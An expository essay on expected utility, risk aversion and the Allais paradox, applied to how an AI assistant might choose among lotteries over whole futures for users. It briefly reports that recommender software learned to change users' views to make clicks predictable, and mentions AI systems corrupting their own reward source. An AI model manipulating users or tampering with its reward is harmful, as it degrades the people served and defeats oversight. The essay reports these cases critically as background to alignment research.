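# Risk attitudes and expected utility over whole futures

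## Rankings, lotteries and utilities over whole futures

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics, and much work in artificial intelligence also uses it. A chooser who follows the theory gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, then averages the utilities within each option, weighted by probability, and takes the option with the highest average. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version in 1738 to explain why sensible people turn down some gambles with a high average payout in money. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as though maximizing the average of some utility function.

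An outcome can be a sum of money, a meal or the result of an operation. Some researchers who study how AI systems could serve people instead treat each outcome as a whole future, meaning a complete course of events from now on, including what people feel about it. No assistant can pick a whole future. If it advises a government on vaccines, each policy it could recommend might lead to any of a vast number of futures, some likelier than others. It therefore chooses between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes, each with its probability. A person's ranking of futures, even a complete one, does not settle which lottery the assistant should choose. The usual way to rank lotteries is by expected utility, which economists and philosophers have argued about since the 1950s.

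### Why rank whole futures

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) proposes machines whose only objective is to realize human preferences. The machines start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behavior. He explains what he means by a preference with a thought experiment. Suppose you could watch two films, each showing a life you might lead in enough detail to be a virtual experience. You could then say which life you prefer, or that you are indifferent. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that an adult's preferences among such lives are roughly consistent. Preferences in this sense "cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future".

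The film test is a little narrow for that last claim. A virtual experience of your own life ends when you die, and most people care about what happens afterwards to their grandchildren and to strangers. Russell counts the lives of others among the things people have preferences about, so the natural reading is that the film continues after your death and shows everyone's lives.

There are two reasons to rank whole futures rather than something smaller. The first is that smaller objects leave things out. Russell's example is the software that selects posts on social media, which its designers typically set to maximize clicks. On his account, it learned to do so by changing the users, since people with more extreme views are easier to predict. The objective ignored the effect on users' opinions, but a whole future includes that effect, so a ranking of whole futures can take it into account.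 The second reason is that the worth of an event often depends on what follows it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) points out that a chess player wants to capture the opponent's queen only because the capture tends to lead to a win. A machine that learned to value the capture for its own sake would have learned the wrong thing.

Marklund and Van Roy represent a whole future as an infinite trajectory, an unending sequence of states of the world and actions taken in them (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a policy determines a probability distribution over infinite trajectories. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a lottery, so they define the human's preferences over lotteries from the start.

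Nobody can state such preferences directly. Marklund and Van Roy concede that a person cannot take in an infinite trajectory, let alone a distribution over such trajectories. People can compare short stretches of a trajectory, but they fill in the rest from their own beliefs. In one example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. Someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will like a move to the left, while someone who thinks the left side is a dead end will dislike it, even though both have the same goal. Russell similarly says that someone choosing between becoming a librarian and becoming a coal miner is comparing "two probability distributions over complete futures", and he adds that this is not easy.

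Futures also change the people who live in them, so a ranking of futures has to specify whose preferences it uses, and from what time. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the standpoint of people at another, as a safeguard against AI systems that corrupt the source of their own reward. When the assistant ranks whole futures, it uses the current preferences of the person it serves, and counts what people will feel later as part of each future.

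### What a ranking leaves open

Take three futures. In A, humanity flourishes for a very long time; in B, it gets by modestly; and in C, it soon goes extinct. Ruth and Tom both rank A above B and B above C. Their assistant can bring about B for certain or take a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Suppose their utilities are as follows.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
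|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | B for certain |
| Tom | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | the gamble |

Ruth and Tom rank all whole futures in the same order, but they disagree about how much risk to take. Ruth accepts a risk of extinction for a chance at A only if the risk is below 10%, while Tom accepts any risk below 60%. If the risk is between those two levels, they want opposite things from the assistant.

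Russell's fallback position is that if the aim is only to avoid catastrophe, it is enough that adults can recognize a catastrophic future when it is described in detail. Ruth and Tom both recognize C as catastrophic. This tells the assistant which future to avoid, but not how large a chance of C to accept for a given benefit.

Ordinal utilities are numbers that record only how outcomes rank, so they can be changed in any way that keeps the order. For example, squaring Ruth's numbers lowers B from 0.9 to 0.81 and leaves A at 1 and C at 0. The new numbers record her ranking as well as the old ones did, but they are not as good a guide to gambles. If she must choose between B and a gamble with an 85% chance of A and a 15% chance of C, she should take B by the old numbers and the gamble by the new ones. Hibbard observes that a utility function can express any complete and transitive preferences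 among outcomes. This is true for the finite sets of outcomes he considers, but if the outcomes are futures, the resulting function is ordinal. Choosing between lotteries requires cardinal utilities, whose differences can also be compared.

### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions apply to preferences over lotteries. A future that is certain to happen counts as a lottery with one entry. Write X ≽ Y when the person finds X at least as good as Y, X ≻ Y when the person strictly prefers X, and X ∼ Y when the person finds them equally good. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. In a common modern version the axioms are these:

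- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. The person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. Good enough odds on the best beat the middle option, and bad enough odds lose to it.
- Independence: for any Z and any p above 0, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z. Mixing both options with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

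Transitivity has the fewest critics. Russell imagines a robot serving a customer who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza the robot brings, the customer would rather have another. The robot can only satisfy the customer's consistent preferences, such as a preference for any pizza over none.

Completeness is much more doubtful for preferences over whole futures. One future may be freer and another less painful, and a person may have no settled view of how to trade freedom against pain. This is different from finding the two equally good, because then a slight improvement to one would make it the better one, and often it does not. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, as part of a wider critique of the preference-based approach, which they consider dominant in research on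 aligning AI with human values. They recommend representations that allow for gaps, such as utilities that are intervals or lists of several numbers, and they deny that a rational agent has to maximize expected utility at all. Hibbard would reply that incomplete preferences do not let an agent choose a most preferred outcome. They may indeed fail to single one out, but they can still rule out every option that is worse than some other, which may help an assistant a good deal.

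Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that it decides a choice however unlikely it is. Someone who would refuse any chance of extinction, however tiny, to get from B to A violates it. Marklund and Van Roy's criterion also violates it, though they do not present it that way. Under their criterion, a lottery with a higher long-run average reward per step always ranks higher, and one-off gains only break ties. For example, one future might give a reward of 1 at every step forever, a second might give a reward of 1 once and then nothing, and a third might never give any reward. A one-in-a-million chance of the first, with the third otherwise, ranks above the certainty of the second, and so does any smaller chance above zero. The criterion still satisfies independence, because it compares averages over lotteries, so independence does not require continuity.

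The argument for independence is that if a weighted coin decides whether you get Z or your choice of X or Y, the coin shouldn't affect which of X and Y you choose. If it lands on Z, your choice makes no difference. Otherwise, you get the one you chose, just as you would have without the coin. Many people find this argument convincing but still violate the axiom in choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

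### From the axioms to utilities

If a ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms, then some function u assigns a number to each future such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. For a finite set of futures, with A the best and C the worst, the proof also shows how to assign the numbers.

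For lotteries that involve only A and C, independence implies that a higher chance of A is always better. (Russell lists this separately and calls it monotonicity.) The person prefers the lottery to B when the chance of A is close to 1, and prefers B when that chance is close to 0. The axioms together imply that there is exactly one chance in between, p, at which B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C. We can then set u(A) = 1, u(C) = 0 and u(B) = p.

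Then take any lottery, say a 30% chance of A, 50% of B and 20% of C. For Ruth, B is exactly as good as a 90% chance of A with C otherwise. By independence she can swap the one for the other inside the larger lottery without gain or loss. After the swap only A and C remain, and the chance of A is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, which is also the lottery's expected utility. For Tom the same sum gives 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Ruth therefore prefers this lottery to a 70% chance of A with C otherwise, and Tom does not. (The swap treats a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries as no different from a single draw with the same final chances.)

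The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by a positive number a and adding any number b changes every expected utility in the same way, so the order of lotteries stays the same. Only changes of this kind preserve the expected-utility representation. If v also represents the same preferences, then B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C requires v(B) = p·v(A) + (1 − p)·v(C). Since u(B) = p, this equals a·u(B) + b, with a = v(A) − v(C) and b = v(C). Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units but agree on every ratio of temperature differences. For Ruth, the step from C up to B is nine times the step from B up to A on any scale.

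Russell once asked his graduate students what chance of winning a billion dollars they would want before giving up a guaranteed ten million. They said around 50%. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning a billion has utility 1, then ten million has a utility of about 0.5, and the first ten million adds about as much utility as the next 990 million.

People's answers vary, so systems that learn from human choices usually assume some noise. In the most common model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticize, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a higher β means a more reliable chooser. If β is 10, Ruth would pick B over the 70% gamble with odds of about 7 to 1, and Tom would pick the gamble with odds of about 20 to 1. Under this model, a system could infer their utilities from enough choices. But people also make systematic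 errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people systematically misjudge high and low probabilities, and the question about B asks them to judge a probability.

The freedom to choose zero and unit also causes a problem when a machine is unsure whose utilities it is dealing with. Russell, in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, notes that a machine which can learn nothing more about its objective may average over the possibilities. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that its user has Ruth's utilities or Tom's. On the scales above, the average utility of B is 0.65, and the assistant prefers B to a 60% chance of A with C otherwise. Multiplying Tom's numbers by ten changes none of his own choices, but the averages become 5.5 for A and 2.45 for B. The gamble is then worth 3.3, so the assistant takes it. The axioms do not determine how to line up the two scales,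 so somebody has to decide that separately.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also do not determine how utility builds up over a future. Many AI systems add the assumption that it is a sum of rewards, one for each moment. Russell traces this assumption to a further condition called stationarity. Under stationarity, if two futures begin with the same event and you prefer one of them, you still prefer it after the event has happened. Russell does not think rationality requires this condition, which rules out preferences that change over time. Marklund and Van Roy take the existence of a suitable reward function as an axiom, so they assume much more than von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

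### Three things called risk aversion

The terms "risk-averse" and "risk-loving" each have at least three meanings. The example does not yet show whether Ruth is risk-averse or Tom is risk-loving in any of these senses.

In economics, a person is risk-averse in some quantity, such as money or lives, if they prefer a sure amount of it to a lottery with the same average amount. Within expected utility theory, this means that utility is concave in the quantity: each further unit adds less utility. In Bernoulli's example, a merchant sending valuable cargo by sea prefers to split it between two ships. On average, as much cargo arrives as with one ship, but he is less likely to lose everything. Whole futures don't come with such a quantity attached, but suppose that A contains 100 billion future lives, B 50 billion and C none. An even chance of A or C then has the same average as B. Ruth prefers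 B, so she is risk-averse in lives, while Tom prefers the gamble, so he is risk-seeking. If B instead contains only 20 billion lives, the lottery with the same average gives a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of C. Tom's utilities are the same as before, but he prefers B to this lottery, so he is now risk-averse in lives too.

Risk aversion can also mean giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability, whatever their utility. No choice of u can express this in general, because it conflicts with independence. The philosopher Lara Buchak has built a rival to expected utility theory on this kind of risk aversion. Disliking unknown probabilities is a different attitude. The economist Daniel Ellsberg found that many people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of colors than on one with an unknown mix.

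Ruth's 0.9 means that she is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of extinction. She may think that life in B would be nearly as good as life in A, or she may think it would be only half as good but strongly dislike gambling with humanity's survival. If her choices satisfy the axioms, u(B) is 0.9 in both cases. Bernoulli thought of utility as a quantity inside the person, the benefit that money brings. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't assume such a quantity, and it gives no reason to read u(B) as a measure of how good B is. An assistant that acts only for Ruth doesn't need to settle whether her utilities measure how good the futures are, but it does once it has to weigh her utilities against Tom's.

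## The Allais choices with whole futures as prizes

Ruth and Tom rank lotteries by expected utility, so they both satisfy the independence axiom. Allais thought a sensible person could violate it, and devised two choices to show how. Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) quotes them from an article by the economists Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko. The first choice is between 100 million French francs (about $285,000 at the time) for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, where both gambles otherwise pay nothing.

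We can call these the safe pair and the long-shot pair. In the safe pair, many people take the certain 100 million because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing. Many of the same people choose a 10% chance of 500 million over an 11% chance of 100 million in the long-shot pair, because the chance is nearly as good and the prize is five times as large.

The futures A, B and C can replace the prizes of 500 million, 100 million and nothing. For the safe pair, suppose a government can either keep a policy that is certain to lead to B or permit a new technology. The technology has a 10% chance of leading to A and a 1% chance of causing extinction, and otherwise leaves the world at B. For the long-shot pair, suppose an asteroid is approaching and there is time to try only one of two plans, both of which will probably fail.

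| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pair: keep B | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Safe pair: gamble | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Long-shot pair: try for B | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Long-shot pair: try for A | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Nora, another user of the assistant, keeps B in the safe pair and tries for A in the long-shot pair.

### Why no utilities fit

Suppose Nora's choices did maximize expected utility. Since she keeps B in the safe pair,

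u(B) > 0.10·u(A) + 0.89·u(B) + 0.01·u(C).

Taking 0.89·u(B) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(B) > 0.10·u(A) + 0.01·u(C).

Since she tries for A in the long-shot pair,

0.10·u(A) + 0.90·u(C) > 0.11·u(B) + 0.89·u(C).

Taking 0.89·u(C) from both sides leaves

0.10·u(A) + 0.01·u(C) > 0.11·u(B),

which contradicts the result from the safe pair. The derivation doesn't assume anything about how good the futures are, so no choice of numbers will help.

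If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, anyone who maximizes expected utility keeps B in the safe pair only if u(B) is above 10/11, or about 0.909, and tries for A in the long-shot pair only if u(B) is below it. Ruth's utility for B is 0.9, just below the threshold, so she narrowly prefers the gamble in the safe pair (0.901 against 0.9) and the try for A in the long-shot pair (0.1 against 0.099). Tom makes the same choices by wider margins. Someone with a utility of 0.95 for B would choose the safer option in both pairs.

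Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of A and a 1/11 chance of C. In the safe pair, Nora has an 89% chance of B whatever she chooses, and she decides whether the other 11% goes to B or to L. In the long-shot pair, she makes the same decision about the 11%, but the remaining 89% goes to C. By independence, only her preference between B and L should matter, so she should choose B in both pairs or L in both.

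Mongin (2018) points out in *The Allais Paradox* that this step also treats an 11% chance of playing L as equivalent to a 10% chance of A and a 1% chance of C. Someone who rejects that equivalence could choose as Nora does and still satisfy independence. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, though most theorists attribute the choices to violations of independence.

### Savage's lottery tickets

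The American statistician Leonard Savage made the same choices as Nora. He was in Paris in May 1952 to present his axioms for expected utility, and Allais asked him the two questions over lunch. In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) reconstruct Savage's reaction from the book he published two years later.

Savage defended his axioms with what he called the sure-thing principle. Suppose you would choose an option if you knew that some event would happen, and would choose it or be indifferent if you knew that it wouldn't. Then you should choose it without knowing, provided that the event is possible. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next presidential election, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he doesn't need to wait for the result.

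To apply the principle to Allais's questions, Savage imagined a lottery with 100 tickets. With futures as the prizes, it looks like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pair: keep B | B | B | B |
| Safe pair: gamble | C | A | B |
| Long-shot pair: try for B | B | B | C |
| Long-shot pair: try for A | C | A | C |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Nora's choice within either pair makes no difference. She can therefore ignore those tickets, and on tickets 1 to 11 the two pairs are identical. Savage asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he reversed his choice in the long-shot pair and concluded that he had corrected an error. But he admitted that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original preferences.

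The sure-thing principle required Savage to change one of his two preferences, but he could equally well have decided to gamble in the safe pair. He compares his mistake to that of a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and feels that another $93.85 for a radio is trifling, until he realizes that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Savage assumes that the second thought is the right one and, as Dietrich and colleagues observe, doesn't explain why. The same choice can be accurately described using either chances or tickets. With the chances written out, you compare a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, which feels like no difference at all, whereas with tickets you notice the one that makes you lose.

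Mongin also credits Hagen with an objection to the table itself. Savage could have put the 10% chance of A in the long-shot pair on tickets 91 to 100. This would leave the chances the same, but the two pairs would no longer match on tickets 1 to 11. Mongin thinks this makes Savage's argument specious, which seems too harsh. If Nora cares only about the chances, she doesn't mind which ten tickets bring A, and Savage can assign them as he likes. The objection works only if she also cares what each ticket would have brought her under the option she turned down.

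### Allais's defense of the pattern

Mongin shows from the records of the Paris conference that Allais used his choices to ask whether a rational person had to follow expected utility. Almost everyone there, including Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson, already accepted that expected utility described real people poorly. Economists now mostly cite the choices as evidence of how people behave.

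He thought rationality required only that your choices form a consistent order, that you use objective probabilities where they exist, and that you not prefer a lottery that gives you a worse chance of doing well at every level. Nora meets all three conditions.

Allais gave two reasons for choosing as Nora does. The first is that a very prudent person will accept a good deal less to be sure of getting it, but has no reason to be so careful when no option is safe. The second is that the possible outcomes of a lottery complement one another. Adding an 11% chance of B to an 89% chance makes B certain, whereas an 11% chance on its own is only a long shot. So Nora can say that the 11% chance is worth more to her in the safe pair.

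Samuelson defended independence with a version of the coin argument. Allais replied that Samuelson was judging the choice after the uncertainty had gone. Before then, Nora is choosing a whole distribution, and whether it contains any risk of extinction depends on all its outcomes together.

Mongin thinks Allais's two reasons show less than Allais hoped. Caring about certainty is like having a particular shape of utility function, which is neither rational nor irrational. Allais's reasons may be enough to show that Nora isn't irrational, but they don't show that there is anything wrong with Ruth.

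Another economist at the conference, Morlat, offered an example that is closer to the choice between futures, because one of the outcomes is death.

| | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk pair: modest prizes | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0 |
| Low-risk pair: chance of a fortune | 2% | 48% | 0 | 50% |
| High-risk pair: modest prizes | 49% | 1% | 50% | 0 |
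| High-risk pair: chance of a fortune | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

In both pairs, choosing the fortune adds one percentage point to the risk of death and turns a 50% chance of 2,000 francs into a 50% chance of a million, so under expected utility the choice should be the same in both. Morlat reported that many of the people he asked chose the modest prizes when the risk was low and the fortune when it was high, and he didn't find this unreasonable. No option has a certain outcome, so a taste for certainty can't fully explain these choices. People seem to feel that going from a 1% to a 2% risk of death is a bigger step than going from 49% to 50%, and many may feel the same about the risk of extinction.

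### How common the pattern is

Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 and much later reported that 46% of his 101 respondents had violated expected utility in these choices. The sample was far from random. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran the best-known experiment in 1979, with smaller sums in Israeli currency. Their safe pair offered 2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Their long-shot pair offered a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500. According to Mongin, 82% chose the certain 2,400, 83% chose the 33% chance of 2,500, and 61% did both. These figures are slightly inconsistent if the same people answered both questions, since at least 65% must then have done both. Kahneman and Tversky chose their numbers to make the pattern show up, and most of the other experiments of the period found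 violations in 27% to 42% of people.

Most people who violate independence in Allais's choices do so in Nora's way, and few do the reverse. Carelessness doesn't easily explain this imbalance. By the algebra above, the gap in expected utility between the two options is the same in both pairs, so someone who follows expected utility but sometimes slips should choose the safer option equally often in each pair. The two kinds of violation should then be about equally common.

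The pattern depends on how the experimenter sets up the choices, and Blavatskyy and his co-authors consider it fragile. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) collects reports that the pattern can fail to appear when the prizes are small, and that it disappears when the experimenter raises all the prizes by the same large amount, so that nobody can end up with nothing. The paper also reports that most people follow expected utility when they see the choices laid out event by event, as in Savage's table.

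Economists disagree even more about a related pattern, the common-ratio effect. People tend to prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so expected utility again rules out the switch. Here, however, slips are a plausible explanation. Dividing the chances by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four. If people are as prone to slips as before, their choices move closer to an even split. The share of a group taking the safer option might fall from 70% to 55%, which looks like the effect although nobody's preferences have changed.

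McGranaghan and her co-authors made this criticism in 2024 and tried another method. They asked people to value each lottery, essentially by giving its certainty equivalent, the sure amount they would find exactly as good. They found no systematic common-ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise distorts valuations too. They prefer to compare choices and to count an effect only if the majority switches sides, since moderate noise can bring a majority closer to half but shouldn't reverse it. They find the effect in 41% of 143 earlier experiments and its opposite in 7%. In McGranaghan's data, each appears 10% of the time. They think the results differ mainly because earlier researchers mostly used numbers from a narrow range in which the effect is likely to appear.

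The evidence therefore suggests that many people choose as Nora does when the questions resemble Allais's, but an assistant can't infer from those choices how the same people would choose among lotteries in general.

### What people do after hearing the arguments

Savage changed his mind, so perhaps others would too if they understood the sure-thing principle. The management researcher Kenneth MacCrimmon tested this on businesspeople in 1968, and many of them moved toward independence after he interviewed them. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky suspected that the interview had talked them into it. In 1974 they gave 29 people a written argument against whichever position they had taken, then let them choose again. As Mongin reports, 17 of the 29 ended up with Allais's pattern. Slovic and Tversky also had a separate group rate the arguments before choosing, and that group's ratings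 favored one position while its choices favored the other.

A recent experiment repeated the written-argument design with 147 people, who saw the choices as numbered tickets and played for real money. At the start, 41% violated the sure-thing principle, about equally often in either direction. After reading the arguments, 32 people gave up their violation, but 33 who had followed the principle now broke it, so the share of violations hardly changed. But afterward 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the reverse. Since Allais's argument persuaded people even with the tickets in front of them, a confusing presentation can't explain every violation.

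In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) come to a conclusion closer to Savage's, that many people regard their violations of the axioms as mistakes. They paid people to say which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with each axiom stated as a general rule. The participants then chose among lotteries and could revise if their choices broke a rule they had picked. Among them, 83% wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, and 75% of those broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34% of those who broke it changed their choices, 16% dropped the rule, and about half did neither.

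*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach, which introduces axioms in the abstract, with experiments that confront people directly. This difference probably explains part of the disagreement. The sure-thing principle is very appealing as a general rule, but less so to someone who can see that following it would mean giving up a certain prize. Among the people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment who settled the conflict, about twice as many sided with the rule as against it. That is decent support for Savage, but an assistant shouldn't assume that Nora would agree with him, even if she has said she likes the principle. It could show her the tickets and Allais's reply, and ask her to choose again.

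### From money to futures

Experimenters can't offer whole futures as prizes, so choices about extinction will always be hypothetical. Some experiments have at least used lives as the stakes. Moskowitz included Morlat's guillotine example in a 1974 experiment, in which people discussed the arguments with one another before choosing again. According to Mongin, they moved toward expected utility, but a significant share kept choosing in Allais's pattern.

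Tversky and Kahneman's more widely known disease problem instead tests whether wording affects choices. A disease threatens 600 people, and 72% of respondents preferred a program that would save 200 of them for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the same programs were described as a certain 400 deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, only 22% chose the certain option. No theory in which preferences depend only on outcomes and their chances can explain this shift, whether or not the theory satisfies independence. If an assistant asked Nora about extinction, the wording of its question might decide the answer.

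The pattern might be stronger with futures, because it seems to need large prizes and a worst outcome that people badly want to avoid. Extinction is much worse than going home with nothing. On the other hand, Nora has never had to choose between futures, and she may have no settled feeling about what a 1% chance of extinction means. Experimenters also tell people the exact chances, which nobody can do for humanity's future.

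No real policy makes B certain, either, so the pattern would rarely affect an assistant's choices about the future if it came only from a preference for certainty. But MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found in 1979 that people still violated expected utility when the safer option was also a lottery, and Morlat's example works the same way. It would therefore be unwise to assume that the pattern disappears when no option is certain.

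### Is it the same extinction both times?

Nora may say that the tables misdescribe the outcomes, because losing everything after turning down a sure thing is worse than losing a gamble that was unlikely to succeed. A whole future includes how people feel about it, so extinction after a government has gambled away a guaranteed B is a different future from extinction by an asteroid that would probably have hit anyway. We can call the first future C* and the second C.

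The contradiction now disappears. The safe pair gives 0.11·u(B) > 0.10·u(A) + 0.01·u(C*), and the long-shot pair gives 0.10·u(A) + 0.01·u(C) > 0.11·u(B). Both can be true if C* is sufficiently worse than C. With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the first inequality requires u(C*) to be below 11·u(B) − 10. If Nora gives B a utility of 0.9, as Ruth does, u(C*) must be below −0.1. If she gives it 0.4, as Tom does, u(C*) must be below −5.6, which would make the difference in utility between the two extinctions more than five times the difference between extinction and a flourishing future.

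The explanation is therefore believable for someone who thinks B is nearly as good as A, but hardly so for someone like Tom. Even −0.1 is a lot to attribute to disappointment alone, since nobody is left to feel it for long after an extinction. Nora might instead care about the folly itself and think it worse for humanity to throw away its future than to lose it through bad luck.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) takes a similar approach for money. Its outcomes include both what the chooser received and what they would have received from the other option. The usual choices in the common-ratio problem violate independence if outcomes are only the prizes received, but not if they include both.

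It matters which feeling is included in the outcome. If Nora is disappointed because she expected to do well, only her chances matter, and it should make no difference whether she sees them as percentages or as tickets. People reportedly do choose differently when they see tickets, which is evidence against this explanation. Regret depends instead on what she would have had if she had chosen otherwise. In Savage's table, ticket 1 gives her the same cause for regret in both pairs, because she gets C and would have had B. Someone moved by regret would therefore choose the same way in both pairs, as most people do when they see the tickets.

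If any difference were enough to make two outcomes distinct, outcomes could always be redescribed so that no pattern of choice violated transitivity or independence. For example, Russell's pizza customer, whose preferences go in a circle, could say that pineapple pizza is one outcome when plain is on offer and another when sausage is, and the circle would disappear. The philosopher John Broome discusses this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and proposes to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

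On this view, Nora satisfies independence if it is reasonable to think C* worse than C, and violates it otherwise. Remorse and folly seem to be good enough reasons to think C* worse. The mere fact that B had been certain doesn't seem to be one, unless Allais was right about certainty, which is what he and Savage disagreed about. Broome's rule gives the axiom some content again, but only for someone who already has a view about what it is rational to care about.

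Labelling every extinction with the option that humanity turned down also makes an assistant's job harder, because Nora's choice in the safe pair is then no evidence of what she would do in the long-shot pair. The assistant can recover some evidence by testing her explanation on other choices. Suppose she says that remorse makes C* worse than C, and that her utility for B is 0.9. She should then prefer C for certain to a 9% chance of A with a 91% chance of an extinction that involves the same remorse, even if the remorse comes from a false report that the government had turned down a safe policy. If she would take the 9% chance, remorse can't explain her choices.

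## Giving extra weight to worse outcomes

Nora may not want to appeal to remorse. She can agree that extinction is equally bad in both pairs and still keep B in the safe pair and try for A in the long-shot pair. Lara Buchak thinks that someone who chooses this way can be perfectly rational. In her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she gives up the independence axiom and ranks lotteries by risk-weighted expected utility (REU), a rival to expected utility theory that lets a chooser give bad outcomes extra weight. The economist John Quiggin had published a very similar rule, now known as rank-dependent utility, in 1982.

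### Why the weights depend on rank

Adjusting each outcome's probability separately is the obvious way to build caution into a decision rule, but it can lead a chooser to reject an option that is never worse than the alternative. Suppose she squares every probability before averaging. An even chance of a future worth 100 or 101 then scores 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25, while 100 for certain scores 100. She therefore prefers the certain 100, although the lottery would give her at least that much. The lottery scores lower merely because it has two possible outcomes instead of one, so its adjusted probabilities no longer add up to 1. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, notes that the original version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose, allowed this kind of mistake and was replaced by a later version largely for that reason.

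Quiggin's solution was to adjust the probability of doing at least this well. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and write P(uⱼ) for the probability of getting uⱼ or better. Then

REU = u₁ + r(P(u₂))·(u₂ − u₁) + r(P(u₃))·(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(P(uₙ))·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The chooser starts with the value of the worst outcome, which is the least she can get, and adds each step up to the next better outcome, multiplied by a weight. The weight is r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is called the risk function. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p², the even-chance lottery between 100 and 101 scores 100 + 0.25 × 1 = 100.25, which is above 100, as it should be.

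If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility, so Buchak's theory permits every preference that expected utility theory permits, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out. A chooser whose r(p) is below p gives possible improvements less weight than their probability and is risk-averse in Buchak's sense. A chooser with r(p) = √p would be risk-seeking. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) describes the rule as giving each outcome a weight that depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better.

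When the probabilities are known, Quiggin's formula and Buchak's are the same. Economists have mostly used his to describe how people behave, while she defends hers as a standard of rational choice and also applies it to a person's own degrees of belief. In her view, a person's utilities and beliefs don't settle how far a chance of doing better makes up for a risk of doing worse. The risk function represents how that person weighs the two, and she holds that rationality permits more than one way of weighing them.

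### Nora's choices under REU

Suppose Nora's utilities are 0 for C, 1 for B and 2 for A, and that her risk function is r(p) = p². B is halfway between extinction and a flourishing future. If she maximized expected utility, she would therefore take the gamble in the safe pair and try for A in the long-shot pair. Her REU for each option is:

- Keep B: 1
- Gamble in the safe pair: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
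- Try for B in the long-shot pair: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- Try for A in the long-shot pair: 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.02

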